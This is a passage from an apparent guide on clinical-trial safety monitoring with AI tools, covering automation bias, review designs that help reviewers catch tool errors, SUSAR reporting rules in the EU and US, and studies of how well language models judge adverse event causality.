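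With a sensitivity of 70%, she dismisses 14 of the 700 flagged cases and misses 225 of the 300 unflagged ones. She now misses 239 cases in total, or 23.9%, so she would do better without the tool. For these values of u and f, the tool reduces missed cases only if its sensitivity is above about 82%.

The next table shows the effect of changing u, with f still at 0.98. The values 0.71 and 0.39 are the mammogram readers' sensitivities on the cancers the tool missed, without and with the tool respectively. They are examples, not estimates for safety staff.

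| Share of unflagged cases the reviewer catches (u) | Missed if s = 0.9 | Missed if s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| 0.39 | 7.9% | 19.7% |
| 0.25 | 9.3% | 23.9% |
| 0 (nobody reads unflagged reports) | 11.8% | 31.4% |

In the right-hand column, the same software helps a reviewer who reads unflagged reports as carefully as before but harms one who relaxes as much as the mammogram readers did.

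A team rarely knows a tool's sensitivity well enough to justify leaving unflagged reports unread, even though the 11.8% in the middle column is below 15%. The test results for the expedited-reporting flag, for example, are consistent with it missing 32% of cases. If it did miss that many, the reviewer in the first example would miss about 25% of all cases, and a team that read no unflagged reports would miss about 33%.

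The three quantities also affect one another. Because people tend to overlook rare errors, u may fall as the tool improves. If most flags are false, the reviewer may start to dismiss true ones, which would lower f. In the outside test of the sepsis alert, for example, only 12% of alerts were correct.

The fair comparison for u is the reviewer's unaided detection rate on the cases the tool misses, which Taib and colleagues measured. Automation bias may not explain the whole gap between u and the 85% of all cases she catches alone, because the cases a tool misses may be difficult for people too.

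A reviewer's unaided performance may change if she uses a tool for a long time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes four Polish centres where doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, a safety reviewer may likewise perform worse after her team switches its tool off than she did before the team adopted it.

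The formula counts only true cases that nobody catches. It leaves out the time spent on false alarms and the harm when a reviewer accepts a false flag and, for example, reports an event as a SUSAR when it is not one.

### From mammograms to adverse event reports

Experiments since Dratsch and colleagues' study strengthen the case that safety reviewers would show the same bias, because wrong outputs also misled people when they worked on written cases and after they had received training. The finding on missing alerts should apply to triage in particular, since a safety officer reading an unflagged report has no cue about where to look.

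The percentages from the reading studies may not apply to safety monitoring. The tools in those studies were wrong on 30% to 47% of the test cases, because researchers need enough errors to measure. A tool with rarer errors would mislead people less often in total, but people might be more likely to miss each error. The mix of cases was also unusual. Two-thirds of Taib and colleagues' mammograms showed cancer, so their readers had good reason to search every image. In the earlier example, only 2 of 884 unflagged reports were SUSARs, so a safety officer might catch a smaller share of the tool's misses than the mammogram readers did.

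Later readings of the same report, sometimes with new laboratory results, protect participants only if the later readers assess the report independently. If the safety officer and the medical monitor both see that the tool did not flag the report, they may both skim it, and the second reading will then add little protection.

The formula suits triage better than causality assessment. Two physicians can usually agree whether a report needed reading the same day, so a team can estimate u and f for a triage tool from its own reports. Physicians rarely agree on causality. Until a team has its own figures for triage, it would be prudent to assume a low value of u, such as 0.25, and the lowest sensitivity that the test results allow. If the tool still does better than unaided reading under those assumptions, the case for using it does not depend on reviewers staying alert.

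## Designing the review so that wrong outputs are caught

Assuming a low value of u keeps a team from adopting a bad tool, but it doesn't help a participant whose liver injury the tool misses. The team can also try to raise u, and to get reviewers to reject more wrong suggestions, by changing what the screen shows, the order in which people work, or who reads which reports. Because clinicians are hard to recruit, many experiments on these changes used members of the public and tasks like pricing apartments. Such experiments are reasonable evidence about which designs help, but poor evidence about how much they would help a medical monitor.

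### Explaining the output

An explanation is whatever the software displays to account for its output. In the jaundice case, a causality tool returned "unlikely related" because the woman once had gallstones. The tool could highlight the word "gallstones" in the narrative. Feature highlights like this mark the parts of the input that most influenced the model, and appear as a heatmap on an image. The tool could also display three similar cases, such as old reports of jaundice that physicians rated unlikely, or link the claim to its source page in her file. Of these explanations, only the link leads the monitor towards the scan that found no stones.

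*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested highlights in a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, with discouraging results. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They read two written cases with chest X-rays but no model predictions, then six with predictions, three of which were systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

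Without the model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. Normal predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The 2.3-point reduction in harm with explanations could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), and even a 7.2-point reduction would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the on-screen explanations gave evidence of the error by showing that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

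Heatmaps added little to accuracy in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, one of the few studies that the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as having a low risk of bias. The surgeons read 25 brain scans and were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The same review describes an experiment with 118 non-experts that compared two kinds of heatmap with counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to change its answer. The counterfactual explanations scored better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these outcomes don't measure whether people catch errors.

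Some of the more favourable results come from studies that could not have detected a harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with the software more often would raise their accuracy.

Showing people how the whole model works can make them worse at correcting its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. One apartment near the end had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the formula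 corrected this price less than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

Seeing the formula put people at a disadvantage, even though it contained the reason for the error. The researchers suspected that the extra detail kept people from noticing how odd the apartment was, and their fourth experiment supports this. When the screen pointed out that an apartment had an unusual combination of features, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. This suggests that a safety tool should display a note about the report, such as "No earlier report in the training data concerns a drug of this class", rather than a chart of the model's workings. However, the researchers knew in advance which apartments were odd, and software will recognise only some of the unusual reports.

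ACRO (2023), the trade association for companies that run trials for sponsors, cited these experiments when it asked FDA to judge tools by their results and not to expect detailed explainability. It presented them as evidence of a trade-off between explainability and model performance, but the experiments did not test this, because the groups differed in how the researchers presented the model. The experiments do support ACRO's other point, that a team should judge a tool by outcomes, which for an explanation means whether users catch more errors.

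Explanations remain useful to the people who build the model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. An engineer who finds this flaw can repair the model before anyone relies on it, but the monitor would have to find it while deciding about one patient. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* also concludes that the time needed to understand explanations can be a substantial commitment for some health professionals.

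A safety team can test whether its reviewers read the tool's explanations by giving them some faulty ones without telling them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test with clinicians, which randomly shuffled which factors the software credited with which effects in ten cases. If a safety team's reviewers accepted the tool's suggestions as often with faulty explanations as with correct ones, the explanations would not be helping them check the suggestions.

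### Explanations that make checking easier

One reason for the poor results, according to Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. In their clearest example, software reports that a maze has a route to the exit. A person would have to solve the maze to check this, unless the software also draws the route, in which case they can see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. A highlight on the word "gallstones" shows what influenced the model but doesn't let the user check whether the conclusion is right.

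Fok and Weld listed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did equally well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but they decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, in studies whose results were already known. The list is therefore more useful for suggesting that explanations help when they allow verification than for testing whether they do.

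*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later experiment that comes closer to a test. In it, 308 US adults each answered eight yes-or-no questions that few people know the answer to, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictitious language model answered each question first and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with a written explanation, three links to real web pages, both, or neither.

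| What came with the answer | Participants correct when the model was right | Participants correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more, even when it was wrong. Links made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, but adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit on wrong answers. The fluent explanations may have made the links seem unnecessary, although some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's people, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half.

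The benefit was still modest. With links alone, participants followed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and they opened a link on only about 28% of the questions that had them. Links also made participants more confident in their final answers, even when the model was wrong. They took about 11 seconds longer with links when the model was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. A medical monitor has more reason to open a link than a paid volunteer does, but she also has many other reports to read. Displaying the relevant sentence from the scan report beside the suggestion would let her read it without opening a link.

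The value of showing similar past cases is harder to judge. In Fok and Weld's list, people who classified images with the nearest matching examples beside them did better than either people or AI alone, but they also did better without the examples. If a causality tool shows three old reports of jaundice that physicians rated "unlikely", the monitor can see that the model is consistent with past judgements, but physicians often disagree about those judgements. The monitor would also have to read the old reports to learn how they differ from the new one, and this would take half an hour at ten minutes per report.

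Source links don't help a monitor find what the tool left out. A monitor can check every sentence in a summary against its source and still not learn that the summary omits the paracetamol the patient took. When the tool doesn't flag a report, it usually gives the monitor no claim to check. And although a link can show that the scan found no stones, it cannot settle whether the drug caused the jaundice.

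### Deciding before seeing the output

Another remedy is to have the reviewer record her own view before she sees the tool's answer, which reduces the tool's influence on her. This is an example of what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. In the forcing conditions, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it to appear, or decide before seeing it and then have the chance to change their answer.

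When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion at once followed its choice of ingredient to remove 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing step. Participants who saw the suggestion at once chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% with a forcing step and 49% without AI. The forcing steps therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Deciding first, clicking and waiting did not differ significantly from one another.

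Over all the questions, the forcing steps made little difference, with participants answering 57% correctly with them and 56% without. Since participants did better with forcing steps when the suggestion was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. The two averages imply about 67% correct on the right suggestions with a forcing step and 72% without. A forcing step may therefore replace one kind of error with another, which is worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one. This is the case in causality assessment, because accepting a wrong "unlikely related" can stop a SUSAR report, whereas rejecting a correct one sends regulators a report they did not need.

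The experiment also shows why users' opinions are a poor guide for choosing a design. Participants found the forcing steps more complex, and those who trusted the AI more or liked the system more tended to perform worse.

The apartment experiments also support this. In the third, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate all twelve prices before telling them about the model. Participants who then saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the third experiment also had a shorter practice phase and no longer put the unusual apartments last.

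Health professionals who answer before seeing the software's advice can still make mistakes, as the student radiographers did on the X-rays that the software misread. Deciding first does not stop physicians from using good advice, since those in the chest pain study by Goh and colleagues improved after seeing GPT-4's. Those physicians knew that the researchers were studying how a recommendation affects decisions, which may have changed how they treated it. Participants in both studies always answered before seeing the advice, so neither study tested the effect of showing it first.

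If the monitor records her first view, the team can measure how far the tool moves her. The third apartment experiment used a measure called weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |tool's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose the monitor first puts the chance that the drug caused the jaundice at 60%, the tool displays 20%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 30 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the tool's, so the weight is 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the tool and 1 if she adopted its answer. You can tell little about her judgement from a single average, so the statistician should calculate one for outputs that later prove right and another for those that prove wrong. Appropriate reliance means a high weight on the right outputs and a low weight on the wrong ones. Reports on which she and the tool agree from the start have to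 be left out because the divisor is zero.

The time needed to record a view before seeing the tool's suggestion depends on the task. A monitor who has to read the whole report anyway needs perhaps half a minute. The method fails when the first answer becomes a formality, for example if she enters "possible" for every report to reach the suggestion sooner. A run of identical first answers would reveal this.

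A delayed display is easier to build but seems less suited to safety reports. Thirty seconds is long enough to look at a photograph of a meal, but a reviewer who needs ten minutes to read a report will not have formed a view by then, and may check her email while she waits. The software could instead show its suggestion once she has opened the narrative and the laboratory results, although she may open them without reading them. If the software shows its suggestion only on request, a busy reviewer may never ask for it, and the team then loses the benefit of the tool's correct outputs.

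### Required reasons

The review form should require the reviewer to write down why she accepts or rejects an output. Many systems ask for a reason only when someone overrules the software, which makes agreeing quicker. Vicente and Matute suggest that people sometimes follow advice against their own judgement because they expect to be blamed if they contradict it and turn out to be wrong. Asking for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees would add to that pressure.

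The reason should name a fact in the source report. "Liver tests normal before first dose, scan shows no stones" takes a minute to write, but the monitor has to open the file to write it, which she doesn't have to do for "Agree with assessment". If she writes the reason after seeing the suggestion, she may just construct a case for it, so it is better to ask for the reason together with her first judgement. Fok and Weld make a similar point about highlights, which people can explain away when they conflict with what they already believe. In DEFT-AI, a supervision model for trainee physicians, trainees state their own diagnostic reasoning before they review the AI's recommendation. Liu and colleagues recommend this model in a narrative review, so the recommendation is expert opinion.

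Writing reasons for all 1,000 reports in the earlier example would take almost 17 hours at a minute each, and people who write that many soon start using stock phrases. A team could ask for reasons only where a wrong answer would prevent further review, such as when the monitor judges a serious, unexpected event to be unrelated to the drug.

### Two independent reviewers

A second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one makes and the second does not. If each misses 15 of 100 true cases and their misses are independent, both will miss only about two of the same cases. The overlap is larger when some reports are hard for everyone. Suppose 20 of the 100 cases have vague reports, and each reviewer misses 11 of those and 4 of the 80 clear ones. Each still misses 15, but both will miss about six of the same cases, even if their misses are independent within each group.

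Two reviewers who see the same tool's output share another source of error. In the earlier example with a sensitivity of 90%, the tool left 100 of 1,000 true cases unflagged and the first reviewer missed 75 of them. If a second reviewer also sees that the tool didn't flag these cases and catches a quarter of the 75, 56 are still missed. If the second reviewer doesn't see the tool's output and catches 71%, as the mammogram readers did when they worked alone, 22 are still missed. These figures optimistically assume that the cases the first reviewer missed are no harder than the rest, but they show the benefit of a second review done without the tool's output. The second reviewer should see neither that output nor the first reviewer's verdict.

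The team also needs a rule for when the reviewers disagree. Acting whenever either reviewer raises a case catches the most cases that need expedited reporting, but it also means acting on both reviewers' false alarms. If each wrongly raises 49 of the 980 reports that do not need expedited reporting, the two together could raise up to 98. Sending disagreements to a third person reduces the false alarms, but she may side with the majority if she knows that the tool agrees with one of the reviewers, so she should decide from the source report before she learns what the tool concluded.

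A second reading of every report is usually too expensive, since 1,000 reports at ten minutes each take 167 hours. In the Swedish mammography trial, software limited this work by sending only the highest-risk images to two radiologists. For a causality tool, a better rule would be to give a second reading to serious, unexpected events that the first reviewer calls unrelated, because nobody may look at those again. The investigator has usually already judged causality without seeing the sponsor's tool. This provides an independent judgement at no extra cost, as long as the tool's suggestion does not lead the monitor to discount the investigator's view.

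### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to add, so many teams will think of them first. In Vicente and Matute's first two experiments, described earlier, people who had been told about a simulated AI's errors followed its wrong advice less often. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the general warning from the second, but it had almost no benefit while people worked with the AI. On the samples that the AI always got wrong, warned participants made errors 32% of the time and unwarned participants 35%, which was not a statistically significant difference. People who worked without the AI made errors on 4% of those samples.

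Participants decided whether a tissue sample showed a fictitious syndrome by judging whether it had more dark or light cells. They had all practised until they could do this, and a wrong recommendation contradicted what they could see on the screen. The same warning probably would not work better for a medical monitor, who has to search a file to find out that a suggestion is wrong.

Knowing how often the AI erred was not enough either, because an error rate does not show which outputs to doubt. In the first experiment, the participants who had received no information about errors followed the wrong advice most often. Yet they later estimated the error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate.

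The warning seemed to have some effect after the researchers switched the AI off. In the third experiment, unwarned participants kept making the AI's characteristic mistake on 24% of samples, compared with 15% for warned participants and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from those who had never used the AI, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. This matters for a safety team when the tool is unavailable and staff sort reports by hand.

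A more specific warning might work better, since these warnings did not specify which kind of sample the AI got wrong. If a safety team knows that its tool misses liver injuries described as "abnormal bloods", it can display a warning about this beside any report containing such words. The warning would direct attention to a particular place in the report, as the note about unusual apartments did, but it can only cover weaknesses the team has already found.

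Training and skill at the task also give only limited protection against wrong outputs. Planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their 20 hours of AI training. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who could do the task almost perfectly alone still followed a third of the wrong recommendations. Training may still help, but completing it is no reason to remove another safeguard.

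What people practise probably matters more than how many hours they train. Liu and colleagues propose exercises in which students receive a case with an AI's list of possible diagnoses and have to find the faults, including diagnoses that are plausible but inconsistent with the patient's physiology. A safety team could build such an exercise from its own closed cases. The monitor might get the jaundice report with the gallstone explanation, and learn afterwards that the normal liver tests before the first dose and the clear scan should have made her doubt it. This gives her practice in opening the file, which a lecture on automation bias does not. New staff also need the exercise, as does everyone when an update changes the kinds of error the tool makes.

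### Reading a sample of the unflagged reports

Warnings and explanations on flagged reports do not help the team catch reports that the tool wrongly left unflagged. Somebody reads each wrongly flagged report and can discover the mistake, but if the safety officer skims a report that the tool should have flagged, nobody learns that she and the tool both missed it. The team will therefore see the false alarms but not the misses, and may conclude that the tool is too cautious.

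Someone therefore has to read unflagged reports again, and the practical way to do it is to read a sample. In the earlier example, 884 of 1,000 reports had no flag, and two of those were SUSARs. A second reader who takes every fifth unflagged report reads 177 of them in about 30 hours and has a 36% chance of finding at least one of the two. This gives individual participants little protection. The sample is mainly useful for estimating how many SUSARs go unflagged, which the team otherwise has no way to know.

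Suppose the team does this for 10,000 reports. The safety officer finds 8 SUSARs among the unflagged reports. The second reader checks a fifth of the other unflagged reports and finds two more, so the officer probably missed about ten. Her detection rate for unflagged cases, the u in the formula for missed cases, is then about 8 in 18, or 44%. Because the second reader found only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 87%. The estimate is still better than assuming that she catches every case, and it becomes more precise as the sample grows. The team can measure the same rate faster with seeded errors.

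The sample has to include reports chosen at random. Reports that scored just below the threshold are more likely to be true cases, but the worst failures may have scored much lower. The early reports of heart inflammation in the earlier example would have some of the lowest scores. A team can spend most of its review hours on the random sample and the rest on reports near the threshold and of kinds that the tool has missed before. Only the random sample supports a simple estimate like the one above.

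The second reader is open to the same bias as the first, because someone who knows that every report in the pile is unflagged will expect to find nothing. If the team mixes in some flagged reports and hides the tool's output, the reader no longer has that cue, and true cases are less rare in the pile. The safety officer may also read more carefully if she knows that a colleague will reread some of her reports, but the team should not count on this.

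Reviewers who decide first can also catch omission errors if they record a judgement on every report before learning whether the tool flagged it. Judging every report largely defeats the purpose of a triage tool, so sampling is more practical for triage.

The time costs in the table assume ten minutes to read a report. Those for recording a view and writing a reason are estimates.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Evidence | Time cost |
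|---|---|---|---|
| Feature highlights | Commission, in theory | Did not repair the harm of biased predictions among 457 clinicians | Varies; substantial for some users |
| Similar cases | Commission, in theory | One image study, with no clear gain over the AI's answer and confidence | Ten minutes per old report |
| Links to source text | Commission, where the claim is a checkable fact | 31.8% correct on wrong answers with links, 21.8% without, among 308 members of the public | 11 to 30 seconds per answer |
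| Note that a report is unusual | Commission | Removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's formula in an apartment-pricing experiment | Seconds |
| Deciding before seeing the output | Commission; also omission if done for every report | With the two other forcing steps, cut following of wrong advice from 64% to 48% among 199 members of the public | Half a minute if the reviewer reads the whole report anyway |
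| Delayed display | Commission | Same experiment, no significant difference from deciding first | 30 seconds per output |
| Required reason | Commission | Argument from incentives; expert opinion | About a minute per report |
| Second independent reviewer | Both, if the tool's output is hidden | Calculation that depends on how independent the reviewers are | Ten minutes per report |
| General warning | Commission | Helped in two experiments on a fictitious task, with little effect on assisted work in a third | Seconds |
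| Training | Commission; omission if it includes unflagged cases | Physicians with 20 hours of training still followed planted errors; no untrained group | Hours per person, repeated after updates |
| Sampling unflagged reports | Omission | Calculation; finds few cases directly but measures how many reviewers miss | About 30 hours to reread a fifth of 884 reports |

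## Reviewing individual adverse event reports with a tool

Whether a second reading is worth ten minutes depends on how a wrong answer would affect the report, and for a single adverse event the reporting rules largely determine that. A sponsor must report an event to regulators within days if it is serious, the drug may have caused it, and it is not already a known reaction to that drug. A tool can be wrong about any of these. The rules protect participants well from some of its errors and almost not at all from others.

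### Three judgements and two deadlines

"Serious" describes the outcome of an event, so a severe headache may not qualify. Under the US rules on investigational drugs, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the serious outcomes are death, immediate risk of death, admission to hospital or a longer stay there, lasting disability and birth defects. Events that need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes are also serious. An event is serious if either the investigator or the sponsor thinks so, so the investigator's finding that an event is serious stands even if a tool leads the sponsor's staff to disagree.

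Europe and the United States differ on causality. Under *Annex III Safety Reporting*, part of the EU's clinical trials regulation, the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's causality assessment. If the sponsor disagrees, the report must contain both opinions. *(Serious) adverse events and SUSARs*, guidance from the Dutch research authority CCMO, adds that the sponsor may upgrade an event from unrelated to related. If nobody can assess causality despite all efforts, the event counts as related.

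Under the US rule the sponsor's judgement decides, whereas under the ICH guideline either party's suspicion is enough. FDA noted this difference in its 2021 draft guidance. According to the consultancy Prometrika, FDA kept it in the final version of December 2025 because the sponsor usually holds the worldwide safety data.

A wrong "unlikely related" rating from a tool is therefore more dangerous in some trials than in others. Under the European rule, it cannot stop a report if the investigator suspects the drug. It does harm when the investigator has also ruled the drug out, or has left the question blank and nobody follows up. Under the US rule, it can also lead the sponsor to overrule an investigator who correctly suspected the drug. A trial with even one site in the EU has the stronger European protection at all its sites, because *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament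 and of the Council* (2014) also covers SUSARs at the trial's sites outside Europe.

The sponsor's reference document for judging whether a reaction is expected is often the investigator's brochure. In an example from the US rules, hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis, because necrosis is more severe. Software that searched the brochure for the word "liver" would wrongly classify the necrosis as expected. A language model might make the same mistake if it has learned that similar drugs harm the liver, but neither the US nor the EU rules let a sponsor call a reaction expected just because the drug's pharmacology predicts it. The EU rules also apply the version of the document in force when the reaction occurred, so the tool needs every dated version.

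| Reaction | Limit in the EU | Limit in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal or life-threatening SUSAR | 7 days after the sponsor became aware of it | 7 calendar days after the sponsor first received the information |
| Any other SUSAR | 15 days after the sponsor became aware of it | 15 calendar days after the sponsor determined that it qualifies |

Investigators must first tell the sponsor about the event. In the EU they have 24 hours, unless the protocol exempts the event. In the United States they must do so immediately, according to WCG, a company that runs ethics reviews. A sponsor in the EU may send an incomplete report to meet the seven-day limit and complete it within eight more days, so the sponsor need not wait for missing test results.

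A team cannot detect causality errors by tracking how many of its SUSAR reports went out on time. If the monitor accepts an incorrect "unlikely related" rating from the tool, the event is never counted as a SUSAR, so the missing report doesn't lower the team's on-time rate.

Blinding limits what the software may display. When an event looks like a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction (SUSAR), a European sponsor breaks the blind for that participant only and keeps the result from the people running the trial. Events on placebo are usually not SUSARs, so a monitor who sees a case change from "possible SUSAR" to "not reportable" could guess that the participant took placebo. The screen should hide the final status from anyone who must stay blinded. Engineers should also avoid training a causality model on that status, because two identical liver injuries would have opposite labels if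 one patient took the drug and the other took placebo.

### How well models judge causality

The most detailed recent test is *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It used 55 post-approval cases from FDA's database, most of them with several suspected drugs, which gave 337 drug-event pairs. Three experts rated each pair on a standard scale of "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", plus two categories for reports that nobody can yet classify. The experts needed two practice rounds before they agreed well enough to start. Four language models then rated the same pairs under six styles of prompt, five times each.

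The best of 24 combinations, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt that made it reason in steps and compare several attempts, matched the experts on 80.4% of ratings. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the best combination was picked using the same cases. Calling every pair "unlikely" would have matched the experts on 60.8%. GPT-5.4, a newer model, reached 68.6% with its best prompt, so a team cannot assume that a later model will judge causality better.

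The results by category matter more to a safety team. Ha and colleagues summarised each with the F1 score mentioned earlier, which is calculated from precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both parts are high. For "possible", it is 2 × 0.310 × 0.277 ÷ 0.587, or 0.293.

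| Experts' rating | Pairs | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 92.0% | 69.7% | 0.793 |
| Probable | 87 | 79.1% | 79.6% | 0.794 |
| Possible | 39 | 27.7% | 31.0% | 0.293 |
| Unlikely | 205 | 90.5% | 89.1% | 0.898 |

An event is rated "possible" when the drug may have caused it but there is another plausible explanation or too little information. That is roughly the level of suspicion at which a sponsor has to report. A report may therefore not go out if the model changes "possible" to "unlikely", as it did for 40.5% of the "possible" ratings, whereas confusing "certain" with "probable" does not stop a report. The published figures imply that the model gave "unlikely" for about 17% of all the ratings in which the experts saw at least a possible link. The F1 of 0.898 for "unlikely" does not reflect this, because most of the pairs were unlikely and the model got those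 right.

Ha and colleagues suggest using such models for triage and having experts closely review the pairs the model labels "possible". This would be a poor safeguard in a trial, because the model gave that label to only about 28% of the pairs that deserved it, so most borderline cases would have other labels. The pairs labeled "unlikely" need the careful reading, at least for serious events. Running the model again would not help much, because it usually gave the same answer.

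The cases were also tidier than real ones. The researchers used only reports with clear start and end dates for every drug, and rearranged the database fields into a standard layout. The models were therefore not tested on reports where a treatment date was missing or had to be found in a rambling narrative.

An earlier study gives grounds to distrust the reasoning a model shows with its answer. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT and Gemini could apply the World Health Organization's step-by-step method for vaccines to 150 reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. ChatGPT agreed with human experts on 71% of reports but followed the method's steps on only 34%. If both figures count whole reports, it reached the experts' answer without following the steps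 on at least 37% of them. Gemini agreed on 53%, followed the steps on 7% and was inconsistent on 46.7%. Both models also failed to recognise some events that were already listed for the vaccines, an error that would affect expectedness in a trial. The percentages are probably out of date, because the study covered one kind of event and models that have since been replaced, but it is still worth checking whether any new tool reaches its correct answers by sound reasoning.

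Reviewing adverse event reports with a tool is difficult partly because the way experts review them has not been fully written down. *Trust but Verify* lists what an FDA reviewer weighs: the drug exposure, the clinical event, the timing between them and other possible causes. But the paper reports no known complete account of how reviewers combine these factors, so there is little to check an algorithm against. FDA reviewers also objected that the software could not take in what they knew from outside the report. A medical monitor would have the same complaint if she had just learned something by telephoning the trial site.

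The same work shows why a team should be careful with labels from another setting. To simplify the scale, the FDA analysts grouped "unassessable" reports with "unlikely" ones, whereas CCMO treats an event that nobody can assess as related to the drug. A model trained on the two-way FDA labels would therefore learn to classify the least informative reports as unlikely to be related, when a European trial should count them as related.

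No review has yet synthesized this literature. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* found 760 records in a preliminary search, of which 196 seemed worth reading in full. Its findings are expected to be submitted by the end of 2026.

### Tools that safety departments already use

The tools that CIOMS lists as in routine use mostly triage, code and match reports about medicines already on the market. Published scores for such tools vary widely by task. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, collected examples from industry and from FDA, where both worked. Software that extracted information from incoming reports had an F1 of 0.91 for the reporter's occupation but only 0.36 for the sentences that described the adverse event. Tools that classified seriousness scored 0.76 to 0.79, and one that assessed causality at Roche scored 0.71 when measured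 against the company's own safety staff. These examples are limited to what developers had published, some of the tools were still in development, and language models have changed a lot since 2022. FDA had put into production a simpler tool that extracts details such as the patient's age from the narrative.

Ball and Dal Pan propose two signs that software might be ready to work without review. Experts should see no obvious pattern in its errors, and the errors should resemble disagreements among experts. The errors of the causality model in Ha and colleagues' study arguably do resemble expert disagreements, since experts also disagree most about "possible". But the errors follow an obvious pattern, because so many of them change "possible" to "unlikely".

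The most promising result in the FDA work came from algorithms that judged only whether a report contained enough information to assess causality. They scored above 0.80, better than algorithms that tried to judge other aspects of causality. For a trial team, a tool that flags a missing dosing history may be more useful than one that labels an event "unlikely related", because the monitor can check in seconds that the history is missing and then knows what to ask the site.

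Differences between trials and routine drug safety monitoring affect which of these tools are worth having. Every trial participant has a code, so duplicate reports are easier to find without machine learning. Coding tools should also work well in trials, because staff use the same medical dictionary. Triage tools transfer less reliably, because the training data for a model built on letters from the public includes few reports from trial sites. A causality tool could use a trial's laboratory tests and dosing records, but only if engineers connect them to it.

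### A liver injury labelled "unlikely related"

Suppose a 61-year-old man joined the arthritis trial on 8 January. His dose doubled on 2 April, as the protocol required, from one capsule a day to two. Participants on placebo also started taking two capsules, so the change doesn't show which group he was in. On 14 April he went into hospital with jaundice and a serious liver injury.

The study nurse writes the narrative from the hospital's letter. The narrative includes the patient's study treatment, which he has taken since January, and a course of antibiotics in March that can injure the liver. It omits the dose change, which is in the trial's dosing record. The nurse leaves the causality question for the investigator, who forgets to answer it. The sponsor receives the report on Friday 17 April.

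The causality tool processes only the narrative. It returns "Unlikely related: three months of treatment without problems; recent antibiotic is a more likely cause."

On Monday the medical monitor has forty reports to read. She sees the tool's suggestion, finds both of its reasons in the narrative and accepts it, so the sponsor sends no report. Everything she checked was accurate, but she mistakenly assumed that the dose had stayed the same because the narrative did not mention a change. A link from the suggestion to its source would have taken her to the sentence about January and made her more confident in the suggestion.

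| Step | What goes wrong in a hurry | What the screen should display |
|---|---|---|
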